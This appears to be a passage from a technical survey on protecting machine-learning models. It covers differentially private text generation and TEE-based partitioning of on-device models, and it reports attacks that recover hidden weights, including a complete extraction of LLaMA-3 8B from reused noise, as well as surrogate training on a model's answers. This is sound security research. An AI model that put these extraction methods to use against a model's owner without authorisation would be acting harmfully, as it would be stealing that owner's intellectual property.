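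The method puts one private record in each prompt, for example with the instruction to write something similar. It runs the model on about 250 such prompts in parallel, clips the token scores from each to between −10 and 10, and averages them. It then samples one token and adds it to all the prompts before computing the next. Because of the clipping, one record can shift the average score of any token by at most 10/250, or 0.04, a lower sensitivity than model-level DP can have. At a temperature of 2, the exponential mechanism then gives an $\varepsilon$ of 0.04 per token.

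Amin and colleagues also use a tighter composition rule designed for this mechanism. For $r$ private tokens, batch size $s$ and clipping bound $c$, and leaving out the small extra cost of the test described below, it is

$$\rho = \frac{r}{2}\left(\frac{c}{s\tau}\right)^2, \qquad \varepsilon = \rho + \sqrt{4\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

With $\delta$ at one in a million, a batch can produce about 87 private tokens at $\varepsilon = 1$ and about 6,800 at $\varepsilon = 10$.

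The total amount of text can be much larger, because each record belongs to only one batch. *SelPE* (2026), a paper on generating structured text privately, notes that the overall privacy loss is then that of the worst single batch rather than the sum across batches. Amin and colleagues could therefore generate 2,500 to 200,000 examples per dataset, while earlier methods of this kind had managed fewer than ten. However, the owner needs many records and about 250 model runs per token.

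Some tokens need no private data. The method also runs a public prompt that contains no records, and uses a noisy test to compare the resulting token probabilities with those based on private records. If the two are close, it samples from the public probabilities with no further privacy loss. This works especially well for structured data, where brackets and field names are easy to predict and as few as 20% of the tokens have to come from private records.

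An experiment with film records in JSON, a strict data format, shows the effect of temperature. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and a temperature of 2, without free public tokens, the method generated 94 records, of which 80.6% had valid syntax. Raising the temperature to 2.5 increased the number of records to 138 for the same $\varepsilon$, but only 4.9% were valid. With free public tokens and a temperature of 2, the method generated 893 records, of which 95.5% were valid.

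Amin and colleagues also found the synthetic text useful for classification. Given 64 synthetic news items as examples, another language model classified 78.7% of real items correctly at $\varepsilon = 1$, compared with 84.7% when given real examples and 24.8% when given none. A classifier trained on the synthetic text still did worse than one trained on text from the best private fine-tuning methods, which can generate unlimited text once the model is trained.

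### Clipping only what the records add

Running a model 250 times per token is expensive, and smaller batches force the clipping bound down until the scores carry almost no information. Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, traced much of this cost to general knowledge of language. Most of the score for "the" or "patient" comes from what the model already knew, and there is no need to protect that. Their method subtracts the scores that the model gives without any private record, clips only the difference and adds the public scores back:

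$$\bar{z} = z_{\text{pub}} + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \text{clip}_C\,(z_i - z_{\text{pub}})$$

Here $B$ is the number of private records in the batch. In a test on medical text, the differences had a range about a tenth as wide as that of the raw scores, so a much smaller bound $C$ distorts them little. For a batch of seven records, 500 tokens and $\varepsilon = 10$, the method's privacy formula gives a bound of roughly 0.6. If the raw scores had to fit between −0.6 and 0.6, the highest-scoring token in the vocabulary would be only about three times as likely as the lowest-scoring one. With InvisibleInk, the public scores keep the text fluent, and the private records move it slightly toward their own content.

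The method also samples only from a shortlist of about 100 likely tokens, as ordinary text generation often does. A shortlist that depended on private records could break the guarantee, because adding or removing one record might change whether a token can be chosen at all. InvisibleInk therefore builds the list from public scores and adds a small margin, so that the list includes every token the clipped records could have pushed onto it.

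Vinod and colleagues generated 1,000 synthetic hospital discharge summaries of up to 500 tokens each, with a model of 1.1 billion weights. They measured quality by MAUVE, a score for how closely a collection of generated texts resembles a collection of real ones:

| Method | Model runs per token | MAUVE at $\varepsilon = 1$ | MAUVE at $\varepsilon = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvisibleInk | 8 | 66.9% | 72.0% |
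| InvisibleInk | 32 | 69.2% | 75.0% |
| Amin and colleagues' method | 128 | no text | 70.1% |
| No private records | 1 | 68.6% | 68.6% |

InvisibleInk matched or beat the older method with far fewer runs. AdaPMixED, which Vinod and colleagues adapted to write whole texts, sometimes used up its budget after about ten tokens. But the last row of the table shows that at $\varepsilon = 1$ and eight runs per token, the private records brought no improvement over a model that had never seen them. At $\varepsilon = 10$ they added between three and six points, though that $\varepsilon$ allows an output to be 22,000 times as likely with a given record as without it.

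InvisibleInk needs access to the model's scores but no training, so a provider can add it to a finished model. Like the previous method, it protects the records in the prompts but not those the model learned from. It also uses up records quickly. One test collection had 1,013 court cases, enough for only about eight texts at 127 records per text.

### Results from 2026

*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) makes private prediction last much longer by changing the guarantee. Differential privacy has to hold for the worst possible pair of datasets. PAC privacy instead assumes a fixed set of possible datasets, each equally likely to be the real one, and limits how much an attacker can learn on average about which one it is.

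Researchers created 128 overlapping selections from a private collection of about 2,000 Wikipedia articles, with each article in exactly 64 of them. They fine-tuned a small set of added weights for GPT-2 on each selection, then secretly chose one selection as the real one. For every token, the service compares the outputs of all 128 models and adds noise to the output of the model trained on the real selection, according to how much the outputs differ. If all the outputs are the same, the token reveals nothing about which selection is real and needs no noise. This happened at 83.4% of positions when the models always chose their top token.

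At the strictest setting, the service kept at least 74% of the accuracy gain from ordinary fine-tuning. An attacker who saw a million tokens could correctly guess whether a given article was in the real selection at most 51.08% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Under matching limits on that attack, PMixED kept only 1% to 3% of the improvement its models would have brought without the privacy limit at a million tokens, while the new method kept 98%. Because the service can run all 128 models as one batch, it took only five times as long per token as a single model.

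This is a large improvement, but it was shown on a small model with one set of selections, and it requires 128 new fine-tuning runs. The guarantee also depends on the attacker's starting uncertainty, and it doesn't stop the model from repeating private text. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani forced some of the models to memorize a test phrase, and the service still produced it at the same rate, even at a setting where an attacker could learn almost nothing from its appearance about which selection was real.

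EPSVec keeps differential privacy while making the privacy loss independent of the amount of text generated. According to *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026), the method compares a model's internal activity on private examples with its activity on text the model wrote itself. It clips this difference, adds noise once and then adds the resulting vector to the model's internal state at every token. The generated text is post-processing of that one noisy vector, so the owner can generate as much as needed. The model's weights stay frozen. However, one vector can probably carry only general features of the private text. Other new methods still use part of the privacy budget for every token. *Private PoEtry* (2026), which combines the probabilities from several private examples in a prompt, divides its total $\varepsilon$ by the maximum length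 of the answer under simple composition.

### Private text can still train a copy

Hiding which model wrote a text is still impractical under these definitions, even with generous assumptions about how predictable the text is. Hiding a single record is becoming feasible, at least for small models and for owners who can accept a fairly large $\varepsilon$ or a weaker kind of guarantee. As with DP-SGD, hiding a record doesn't stop a rival from copying the model, and Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani describe model extraction as a separate threat.

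Researchers in this field even judge privately generated text by how well another model learns from it. Vinod and colleagues trained a classifier on 500 synthetic restaurant and business reviews that InvisibleInk had generated at $\varepsilon = 10$. The classifier assigned real reviews to the correct one of ten business categories 64.9% of the time. An attacker does much the same without the owner's consent when he trains a surrogate on harvested answers.

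PMixED's budget of 1,024 tokens would hinder such an attacker, but it would also cut off every honest customer after about two replies. The methods from 2026 remove that obstacle for both the attacker and the customers. A service that can release a million tokens, or any number, without exposing a record also gives an attacker that much more text to train on.

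## Splitting a model between protected and open hardware

Adding noise to a model's answers does not protect a model on a customer's phone or camera, where an attacker can target the weights directly. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of research from 2019 to 2025, describes a study in which researchers searched more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. Another team built a tool that could reuse the models from 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, bypassing license checks where necessary.

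Running the whole model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) is the obvious remedy, but it is very slow. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, say the slowdown can reach 50 times. They also tested three image classifiers on a desktop computer with Intel's SGX and a consumer graphics card. The classifiers processed 103 to 495 images a second on the graphics card but only 1.6 to 7.7 inside the TEE, below the roughly 30 a second that a real-time service needs.

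Model partitioning avoids most of this slowdown only if the protected part is small, so the owner has to know which part matters most.

### Five ways to choose the protected part

A neural network for images mostly alternates between two kinds of layers. Linear layers, including the convolutions that scan an image for patterns, multiply their inputs by weights and add up the results. They hold nearly all the weights and take nearly all the computing time. Non-linear layers apply a simple fixed rule, most commonly ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Engineers call the layers near the input shallow and those near the output deep.

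Zhang and colleagues sorted ten designs published between 2018 and 2023 into five families and tested one design from each:

- DarkneTZ shields deep layers, in this test only the last one. Its designers had found that the last layers reveal the most about which records were in the training data.
- Serdab shields shallow layers, here the first four. Its original purpose was to hide a customer's input from an untrusted cloud server.
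- Magnitude shields the 1% of weights with the largest absolute values, along with the ReLU layers, because noise in a few weights can ruin a model's accuracy.
- SOTER shields intermediate layers, a random 20% of the total, and multiplies the weights in the other layers by a secret number.
- ShadowNet shields the non-linear layers and disguises the linear ones by transforming and shuffling their weights. The graphics chip computes with the disguised weights, and the TEE converts the results back.

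The designers of such systems had usually tested them by giving an attacker the exposed part of the model and letting him retrain the rest. The resulting copies were about as poor as those made with only black-box access. But according to Zhang and colleagues, these tests assumed a naive attacker who did not use public pre-trained models.

### Filling the gap with a public model

Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker such a model. They trained three well-known image classifiers, AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16, on four datasets: small photographs in 10 categories (CIFAR10) or 100 (CIFAR100), larger photographs (STL10) and faces (UTKFace). They started each of the twelve from a public pre-trained model, as many developers do.

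The attacker works out the model's architecture and downloads a public model of the same kind. He replaces its weights with every private weight he can read on the graphics chip, so public weights remain only where the private ones are shielded. He then queries the device and trains the combined model on the answers. Zhang and colleagues allowed him fewer queries than 1% of the number of training examples, which is fewer than 500 for CIFAR10, and gave him only labels, without confidence scores.

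This table gives the accuracy of the attacker's copies. The middle column covers one case, ResNet18 on CIFAR10. The last column averages all twelve cases, after dividing each copy's accuracy by that of a copy made when the whole model was in the TEE.

| Defense | Accuracy of the copy, ResNet18 on CIFAR10 | Average relative to full shielding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 4.28 |
| DarkneTZ (last layer) | 87.6% | 3.92 |
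| Serdab (first four layers) | 93.9% | 4.03 |
| Magnitude (largest 1% of weights) | 89.9% | 3.91 |
| SOTER (random 20% of layers) | 92.6% | 3.76 |
| ShadowNet (non-linear layers, rest disguised) | 91.6% | 4.28 |
| Whole model in the TEE | 19.9% | 1.00 |

On average, the best of the five defenses was only slightly better than no defense. DarkneTZ offers little protection because it hides only the last layer, which in a ResNet18 with ten categories has 5,130 of the model's about 11 million weights. An attacker who can read the rest can largely reconstruct this layer with a few hundred labeled images. Shielding the first layers probably fails because they mostly detect edges and textures, so the public model's first layers are a good substitute.

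ShadowNet disguises every weight it exposes, yet on average it did no better than leaving the model unprotected. The attacker used the public model to recover about 95% of the disguised weights. The attack probably works because private training moves most weights only a little from their public values, so the attacker can match each disguised group of weights to the public group it most resembles.

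Results varied widely around these averages. For the face photographs, even a copy of a fully shielded model was right 45% to 49% of the time, so no attack could do much more than double that. For VGG16 on CIFAR10, the unprotected model was more than six times as accurate as the copy of a fully shielded one. SOTER and ShadowNet partly succeeded with AlexNet on STL10, where they kept the copy's accuracy below 38%, compared with 77% for no shielding and 15% for full shielding.

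*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to five models and twenty cases, with similar results. Copies of partly shielded models were on average 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as copies of fully shielded ones, and copies of unshielded models were 4.57 times as accurate.

The partitions also protected training records poorly. Zhang and colleagues used the copies for membership inference, which means guessing whether a record was in the training data. DarkneTZ was designed to prevent this attack, but their guesses against it were right 64% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing.

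### How much the owner would have to shield

An owner could respond by moving more of the model into the TEE. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the computation each method had to shield before copying became as hard as it was with full shielding. The average was 82% for deep layers, 91% for large weights and 95% for both shallow and intermediate layers. (ShadowNet has no such setting to adjust.)

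At that level, partitioning saves very little time. Zhang and colleagues cite a measurement that computation in a TEE is about 30 times slower than on a graphics chip. If a share $f$ of the work runs in the TEE, a query takes about

$$(1 - f) + 30f$$

times as long as on the graphics chip alone, leaving aside the time needed to move data between the two. With 82% in the TEE, this is about 25 times as long, compared with 30 for the whole model.

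The averages also give an owner little guidance. In the extended study, shielding the largest weights of a ResNet34 protected it fully at 5% of the computation on face data, but the same method needed 20% on CIFAR10, 95% on CIFAR100 and the whole model on STL10. Zhang and colleagues found no way to predict these figures, so an owner would have to attack his own model at many settings to find one that works, and repeat this for every new model or dataset.

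Protecting training records required less shielded computation. Shielding deep layers that accounted for an average of 17% of the computation reduced membership inference to random guessing. Deep layers were therefore a sensible choice for DarkneTZ's purpose, but DarkneTZ shielded too few of them.

Zhang and colleagues attribute all these failures to what they call training before partition. The owner trains a public model on private data, then looks for the sensitive part. But ordinary training adjusts every weight, so what the model learns from the private data is spread throughout it. Wherever the owner then splits the model, some of that information stays on the open side, and public weights are often good enough to replace the protected ones.

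### Training only what stays hidden

In their alternative, TEESlice, the owner chooses which part of the model to expose before training rather than after, and never trains that part on private data. An earlier and simpler design of this kind, eNNclave, ran public layers on open hardware and kept only the last layer, which was private, inside the TEE. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it lost 34% of the model's accuracy on average, because a single private layer at the end could not make up for what the public layers had not learned.

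TEESlice instead adds small private pieces throughout the network:

1. The owner chooses a public pre-trained model as the backbone and freezes its weights. Zhang and colleagues used ResNet18.
2. The owner attaches many small private layers, called slices. Each slice takes the output of one backbone layer, processes it and adds the result to the input of a layer a step or two further on. A slice is about 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it connects to.
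3. The owner trains only the slices on the private data. Each has an importance factor that scales its output, and training penalizes complexity, so the factors of less useful slices shrink.
4. The owner removes the slices with the smallest factors, retrains the others and checks the accuracy. If the model keeps at least 99% of the accuracy of an ordinary model, the owner removes more, and otherwise continues training.
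5. On the device, the remaining slices and the backbone's non-linear layers run in the TEE, and the backbone's linear layers run on the graphics chip.

An attacker who reads the graphics chip's memory finds only weights that he could have downloaded. The third and fourth steps together took about as long as training the original model normally.

### Masking the data that leaves the TEE

Hiding the slices is not enough if the attacker can watch their inputs and outputs. He could work out the weights of a linear layer from enough input-output pairs, as the rival did with the bank's scoring formula. *TBNet* (2024) argues that an attacker who monitors what enters and leaves DarkneTZ's shielded layers can train substitutes for them.

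TEESlice therefore encrypts the data with a one-time pad, a random mask that the TEE uses only once. Let $g$ be a linear layer of the backbone and $h$ its true input. The TEE adds a random $r$ and sends only the sum to the graphics chip. Because the layer is linear,

$$g(h + r) - g(r) = g(h)$$

so the TEE can subtract $g(r)$ from the result and recover the true output. Take a layer that computes $2a + 3b$ and the input (4, 1), for which the right answer is 11. With the mask (50, 70), the graphics chip receives (54, 71) and returns 321. The mask alone gives 310, and subtracting it leaves 11. In the real system the numbers wrap around at a large prime, so every masked value is equally likely whatever the true input was.

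Masking does not work for non-linear layers. If the true input to a ReLU is −5, the output should be 0. With a mask of 50, the graphics chip would receive 45 and return 45, and subtracting the ReLU of the mask, which is 50, would give −5 instead of 0. The TEE therefore runs the backbone's non-linear layers itself, even though they contain no secrets. They account for only about 1.5% of the computation.

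The attacker could also tamper with the graphics chip's results and watch how the final answer changes, in order to learn about the slices. TEESlice checks for this with Freivalds' algorithm, a quick test of matrix multiplication from 1977. If the layer's weights form a matrix $W$, the TEE picks a random vector $s$, computes $Ws$ in advance and checks whether

$$(h^{\top}W)\,s = h^{\top}(Ws)$$

The graphics chip supplies the product $h^{\top}W$, and the TEE checks it using only vector multiplications. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, the check takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million, and a wrong result would almost never pass.

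### What TEESlice gains and costs

Copies of models protected by TEESlice were on average 1.23 times as accurate as copies of fully shielded models, and membership inference was no better than guessing. The TEE did 4.95% of the computation on average, with less than 1% for VGG16 and up to 12% for AlexNet. Zhang and colleagues also tested TEESlice on BART, a language model, using three text classification tasks. Copies were right 55.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% under full shielding and 81.5% with no shielding.

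Despite the 1.23 figure, not every case came close to full shielding. For VGG16 on CIFAR10, the copy's accuracy was 30.9% with TEESlice and 14.6% with the whole model in the TEE. Both copies were still poor compared with the unprotected model, which scored 93%.

Zhang and colleagues say that TEESlice causes no loss of accuracy for honest users, but this is true only on average:

| Model that TEESlice replaced | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | STL10 | UTKFace |
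|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 83.7% → 86.4% | 56.5% → 62.0% | 76.5% → 80.2% | 89.4% → 88.9% |
| ResNet18 | 95.5% → 93.7% | 79.9% → 76.8% | 87.5% → 86.2% | 87.0% → 88.2% |
| VGG16 | 91.6% → 93.1% | 73.0% → 73.1% | 89.7% → 89.4% | 89.2% → 89.5% |

Every row used a ResNet18 backbone, so AlexNet's accuracy rose mostly because TEESlice replaced it with a better network. The second row is the fairest comparison because both versions have the same basic architecture, and there accuracy fell on three of the four datasets. On CIFAR100 it dropped from 79.94% to 76.79%, more than the 1% loss the pruning rule is supposed to allow. With a frozen backbone and small slices, the model could adapt less to the 100 categories than one whose weights could all change.

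TEESlice processed between 41 and 86 images a second, on average 18 times as many as a fully shielded model and enough for real-time use. It was still between 1.4 and 12 times slower than an unprotected model. The graphics chip, which did most of the arithmetic, took less than 3% of the time. Computing the slices took 40%, moving data between the processors 36%, and the non-linear layers 21%.

These figures exclude the work of preparing the masks. To remove a mask, the TEE needs $g(r)$ for every linear layer, and computing it takes as much arithmetic as running that layer on real data. Each mask works for only one query, so a TEE that prepares its own masks must still do the backbone's linear computation once per query, though it can do so in advance. A phone that answers a few questions a day can prepare masks while it charges, but a security camera that processes 30 frames a second has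 no idle time for this. Li and colleagues note that the owner's server could compute $g(r)$ and send it to the TEE, but this adds a lot of communication, and the server then does nearly as much work as if it hosted the backbone itself.

All these speeds were also measured on older technology, using classifiers from 2012 to 2015 and a computer with a 2016 graphics card. Newer processors have much larger protected memories, but Zhang and colleagues expected graphics chips to remain much faster.

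### Copying through the answers

Even with a perfect partition, an attacker can still see the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a model that runs entirely in the TEE and returns only labels as the upper limit of the protection partitioning can provide.

That limit looks high in the main results because the attacker could send few queries. Further tests with up to 30,000 queries also found no significant difference between TEESlice and full shielding. This is a good result for TEESlice, but it also means full shielding gives no extra protection against an attacker with more data.

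An attacker who owns the device has little reason to stop at 500 queries. For ResNet18 on CIFAR100, TEESlice processed 47 images a second. At that rate, the attacker could label 50,000 images, the size of the original training set, in about 18 minutes. If the TEE first had to prepare each mask at the speed of a fully shielded model, the labeling would take about two hours.

Returning only labels slows an attacker down. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 popular Android apps that run models on the phone, and all of them showed users only labels, so their assumption of label-only output was realistic for classifiers. It doesn't apply to a model that writes text, whose answers contain much more for a surrogate to learn from.

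An owner could run a noise defense such as BDPL inside the TEE, where the attacker can't switch it off. But BDPL checks each query with many extra runs of the model, and all of them would have to pass through the slow part of the system. Zhang and colleagues regard defenses against query attacks as a separate problem.

The upper limit also holds only if the TEE keeps its contents secret. Zhang and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secret data from traces such as timing or memory use. Li and colleagues exclude both side-channel attacks and physical attacks on the chip. Tsiatsikas and colleagues count both among the threats to models on devices and note that researchers have repeatedly found ways around hardware isolation.

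### Designs since 2023

Tsiatsikas and colleagues found 44 papers on defenses for models that run on devices, and 15 of them involve splitting the model in some way. Several newer designs are meant to make the exposed part useless on its own.

MirrorNet (2023) runs a deliberately weak backbone on the open processor, while a small companion network in the TEE corrects its intermediate results. Data flows only into the TEE, so the attacker never sees the corrections. *TBNet* argues that MirrorNet still reveals the original architecture, and Li and colleagues add that the backbone leaks some private information. TBNet starts with two identical branches, one exposed and one in the TEE. During training, the owner repeatedly prunes the exposed branch until it is of little use to a thief and transfers its knowledge to the protected branch. The TEE merges the results of both branches and releases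 only the final answer. FakeNN (2024) is similar and limits how much the exposed backbone can learn in the first place.

TSQP (2025) is for quantized networks, which store weights as small integers to save memory. Factors called scales convert the integers back to their real size, and TSQP keeps some of these scales in the TEE, an idea similar to SOTER's secret multiplier. An attacker with a similar public model might be able to estimate the missing scales. To counter model stealing, TSQP also makes the model's parameters less similar.

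GNNVault (2025) applies Zhang and colleagues' principle, partitioning before training, to graph neural networks, which learn from connections such as those between people in a social network. A backbone trained on public data runs on open hardware and gives a rough result. A second model in the TEE, trained on private data, then corrects that result using the real connections.

All of these except possibly TSQP require the owner to train the model in a special way. T-Slices (2023) doesn't, so an owner could apply it to an existing model. It cuts each layer into pieces small enough for the TEE, then loads, decrypts and runs them one after another. This doesn't change the model's accuracy or expose any weights. It solves the memory problem but not the speed problem, because all the computation still takes place in the TEE. ASGARD (2025), which is for phones with older Arm chips, extends the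 protected area to include the device's accelerator, so the owner doesn't have to split the model.

The evidence for these designs comes largely from the people who built them. Tsiatsikas and colleagues classified the designs and summarized the designers' claims, but did not attack the designs under the same set of conditions. Zhang and colleagues had done that with the earlier five, which had also looked safe in their designers' own tests.

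### Finished models and models without a public backbone

TEESlice can't protect most finished models, because the private information is already in every weight. Suppose the owner started from public weights $W_{\text{pub}}$ and private training changed them to

$$W = W_{\text{pub}} + \Delta W$$

The owner could run $W_{\text{pub}}$ on the graphics chip and put the difference, $\Delta W$, in the TEE. But after ordinary training $\Delta W$ has as many entries as $W$, so the TEE would do as much multiplication as if it held the whole model. The owner could look for a smaller approximation of $\Delta W$, but would probably have to retrain it to restore the lost accuracy. Otherwise the owner has to train again from the public backbone on the original training data and replace the deployed model.

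Language models adapted with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which many developers use, are an exception. LoRA leaves the public weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices beside each large one, so $\Delta W$ is small from the beginning. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the large matrix has 16.8 million weights, while two thin ones of width 8 have about 65,000 together. A company that fine-tuned a public model this way has already separated its private weights from the public ones, and could move the private ones into a TEE without retraining them.

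Li and colleagues built their version of TEESlice for language models on LoRA, with the thin matrices as the private slices. They report the same level of protection as shielding the whole model. The difficulty is attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the text. A linear layer multiplies data by fixed weights, so the TEE can calculate the effect of a mask in advance. Attention multiplies two quantities, $q$ and $k$, that both depend on the user's text. With a mask on each,

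$$(q + r_q)(k + r_k) = qk + q\,r_k + r_q\,k + r_q\,r_k$$

Only the last term is known before the query arrives. To recover $qk$, the TEE would have to compute the two middle terms itself, and each takes as much work as the multiplication being offloaded.

Li and colleagues therefore replace some of the attention steps with a simpler kind that uses fixed weights and works with masks. Replacing all of them would make the model much worse, so the choice of which ones to replace is learned during training. This requires the owner to retrain the model. An owner who doesn't want to retrain has to run attention inside the TEE, which gets slower as the text gets longer.

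A company that trained its own foundation model from scratch has no public backbone to expose, because all of its weights are private. If it published most of them to serve as the backbone, it would give away what it wanted to protect. It could build on another developer's public model, but the slices would then have to supply everything that makes its own model better. If the difference in quality is large, the slices would probably be too large for the TEE. The company can still run the whole model in protected hardware, or it can put its private weights on the open processor in disguised form, as ShadowNet did for image classifiers.

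## Disguising the exposed weights of a language model

Another way to partition a model is to disguise its weights after training. The TEE transforms each weight matrix with secret numbers, and the open processor stores the disguised version and multiplies with it. The TEE then removes the effect of the disguise from the result. The owner doesn't have to retrain the model, and honest users get the same answers as before.

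For a layer with input $x$ and weights $W$, the graphics chip holds a disguised matrix $\widetilde{W}$ and returns $x\widetilde{W}$, from which the TEE recovers $xW$. The need to hide $W$ from an attacker who reads $\widetilde{W}$ conflicts with the need for the TEE to recover $xW$ with far less work than computing it directly.

### Why a cheap disguise has a pattern

For one token passing through a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a typical size in a model with eight billion weights, computing $xW$ takes 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, multiplications. The safest disguise adds a separate random number to every weight, so the graphics chip holds $W + R$ and returns $xW + xR$. The TEE then has to subtract $xR$. But $R$ is as large as $W$, so computing $xR$ takes the TEE as many multiplications as computing $xW$ itself. It can't compute $xR$ in advance either, because $x$ depends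 on what the user typed.

The TEE needs a mask whose effect it can compute with fewer multiplications. Suppose $R = AB^{\top}$, where $A$ and $B$ each have 4,096 rows but only 8 columns. The TEE multiplies $x$ by $A$, which gives eight numbers, and then multiplies those by $B^{\top}$. This takes about 65,500 multiplications, 256 times fewer than before. But the mask's 16.8 million entries are now computed from only about 65,500 secret numbers, so they follow a pattern that an attacker can look for.

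Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found that the main published disguises all use the same four building blocks. In this table, each column of $W$ holds the weights that produce one of the layer's outputs:

| Building block | What it does to the weights | Multiplications (or divisions) to undo it for one token |
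|---|---|---|
| Permutation | shuffles the columns | none |
| Scaling | multiplies each column by its own secret number | 4,096 |
| Sparse mask | adds secret numbers to a few weights (here 1%) | about 168,000 |
| Low-rank mask | adds a mixture of a few secret directions to each column (here 8, so the rank is 8) | about 65,500 |
| Fully random mask, for comparison | adds a separate secret number to every weight | about 16.8 million |

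For example, a layer with two inputs and three outputs might have the columns (2, 3), (1, 5) and (4, 0), so the input (4, 1) gives 11, 9 and 16. If the TEE has shuffled the columns, the graphics chip returns these outputs in a different order and the TEE restores the order. If the TEE has doubled the first column to (4, 6), the chip returns 22 for that column and the TEE halves it to get 11.

For a low-rank mask, the TEE might choose the secret direction (1, 2) and add three times this to the first column, which becomes (5, 9). The chip returns 29. The TEE multiplies the input by the secret direction, which gives 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6, and subtracts three times that from 29, leaving 11. It can add other multiples of (1, 2) to the other columns and use the same 6 to correct all of them. Sharing one direction reduces the computation the mask requires, but it also means that every masked column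 contains a multiple of the same secret direction.

### Shuffling the weights

Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *TransLinkGuard*, designed a disguise for transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. TransLinkGuard shuffles the rows of each layer's weight matrices in a secret order that differs from layer to layer. A shuffled layer gives the right result only if the numbers in its input follow the same order. With $\pi$ as the matrix that does the shuffling,

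$$(x\pi)(\pi^{\top}W) = xW$$

The two shuffles cancel, so the graphics chip can compute attention on the true values. TEESlice had to run attention in the TEE or replace some of it with a simpler kind, which required retraining.

Each layer's output is in that layer's order, so the TEE has to rearrange it for the next layer. An attacker who could compare the data before and after this step would see how the order had changed, so the TEE adds a one-time pad to the data before sending it to the GPU for a matrix multiplication. When the result comes back, the TEE removes the effect of the pad and rearranges the numbers.

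Li and colleagues describe the method as plug-and-play because it starts from a trained model. They report that the TEE's extra work was negligible and that an attacker with less than 1% of the training data did about as well with black-box access alone as with the disguised weights.

There are more than $10^{13{,}000}$ ways to shuffle 4,096 rows, so an attacker can't find the right one by trying them all. But shuffling doesn't change the numbers within a row, so the attacker can instead match the private rows to the rows of a public model, as with ShadowNet.

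### Changing the numbers

Other designs change the weights themselves. Zhou and colleagues treat TSQP, which hides its scales, as a form of scaling. Scaling a column changes its length but not its direction, which is the proportions between its weights. For example, doubling the column (2, 3) gives (4, 6), which still has nearly the same direction as a public column of (2.1, 2.9). LoRO (2025) instead uses a low-rank mask and changes it from time to time.

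*Game of Arrows*, another paper from 2025, showed that an attacker can use these directions to defeat both permutation and scaling. It proposed ArrowCloak as a remedy, which Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*. ArrowCloak turns each column $w_i$ into

$$\overline{w}_i = p_i w_i + q_i v$$

and then shuffles the columns. The secret numbers $p_i$ and $q_i$ differ from column to column, but all the columns of a matrix share the secret direction $v$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the TEE can undo the disguise with about 12,000 multiplications and divisions per token.

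*Game of Arrows* found in tests that the disguised columns differed from the public ones nearly as much as random columns would, and that its own attack did little better than black-box access. The paper also argued that recovering the weights would mean solving "learning with errors", the problem of finding secret numbers from many linear equations that each contain a small random error. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard and have built many encryption methods on it.

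### The cost of a fresh one-time pad

TransLinkGuard's one-time pad has the same drawback as TEESlice's masks. The TEE has to compute the effect, $mW$, of a new pad $m$ for every token and every layer. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) measured this overhead in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*.

In LLaMA-3 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, the matrix involved has 14,336 × 4,096 weights. It takes up 224 megabytes in the number format the pad requires, more than the protected memory of many devices. On a server processor, computing $mW$ took over 70 milliseconds per layer, or more than two seconds per token. At that speed, a phone would need about 19 minutes of idle time to prepare the pads for one 500-token reply.

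One shortcut is to compute the effects of a few random vectors when the system starts, then make each new pad by mixing these vectors in random proportions. With ten vectors, the computation time falls to 0.23 milliseconds per layer, and the wait for the first token of a reply to a 128-token prompt falls from 187 seconds to 3.6 seconds.

However, pads made this way are not really random, because every mixture of the same ten fixed vectors lies in the same ten-dimensional subspace of a 14,336-dimensional space. An attacker who has seen slightly more than ten pads can identify that subspace and knows that all later pads will lie in it. The other 14,326 dimensions contain no noise.

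Saini and colleagues tested this on their own simulation of TransLinkGuard with reused noise and recovered LLaMA-3 8B completely. The copy solved 82.34% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the same share as the original. It ran at 240 tokens a second without the TEE, compared with 18 for the protected version. They gave no black-box reference, but one is hardly necessary for an exact copy. Recovering one layer's secret order took about 6 minutes for this model and would take about 100 minutes for a model with 405 billion weights. Using more vectors only delays the attack, and a 128-megabyte TEE has room for at most about 56 of them.

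This attack doesn't depend on a public model, so it also threatens a company that trained its weights from scratch. But it works only if the TEE reuses noise, which Saini and colleagues consider practically unavoidable for large models. Their attacker could also feed the TEE inputs of his choice. A version of the defense that used fresh noise for every token would resist the attack, but it would take 37 to 55 times as long to run. They measured that slowdown with single-threaded code, so a better implementation could probably reduce it.

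SOTER and TSQP have the same weakness in how they check the graphics chip's work. Both mix hidden test inputs, made from a small fixed set of vectors, into the real data. An attacker who has learned where those vectors lie can answer the tests correctly and tamper with everything else.

### Whether SLIP offers more

SLIP (2024) divides a model's weights between a trusted machine and an untrusted one, which holds part of each weight matrix. The trusted machine uses a one-time pad to mask the data it sends to the untrusted machine, then removes the pad's effect with a correction stored in advance.

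As long as the trusted machine uses each random pad only once, an attacker who watches the traffic learns nothing about the hidden part of the weights. This guarantee is stronger than that of any of the disguises because it doesn't depend on attackers failing to spot a pattern.

However, the guarantee doesn't cover what the exposed part reveals. One-time pads can't stop an attacker from filling in the missing part with a public model, which was also possible with earlier partitions. How well SLIP protects a model therefore also depends on how the owner divides the weights.

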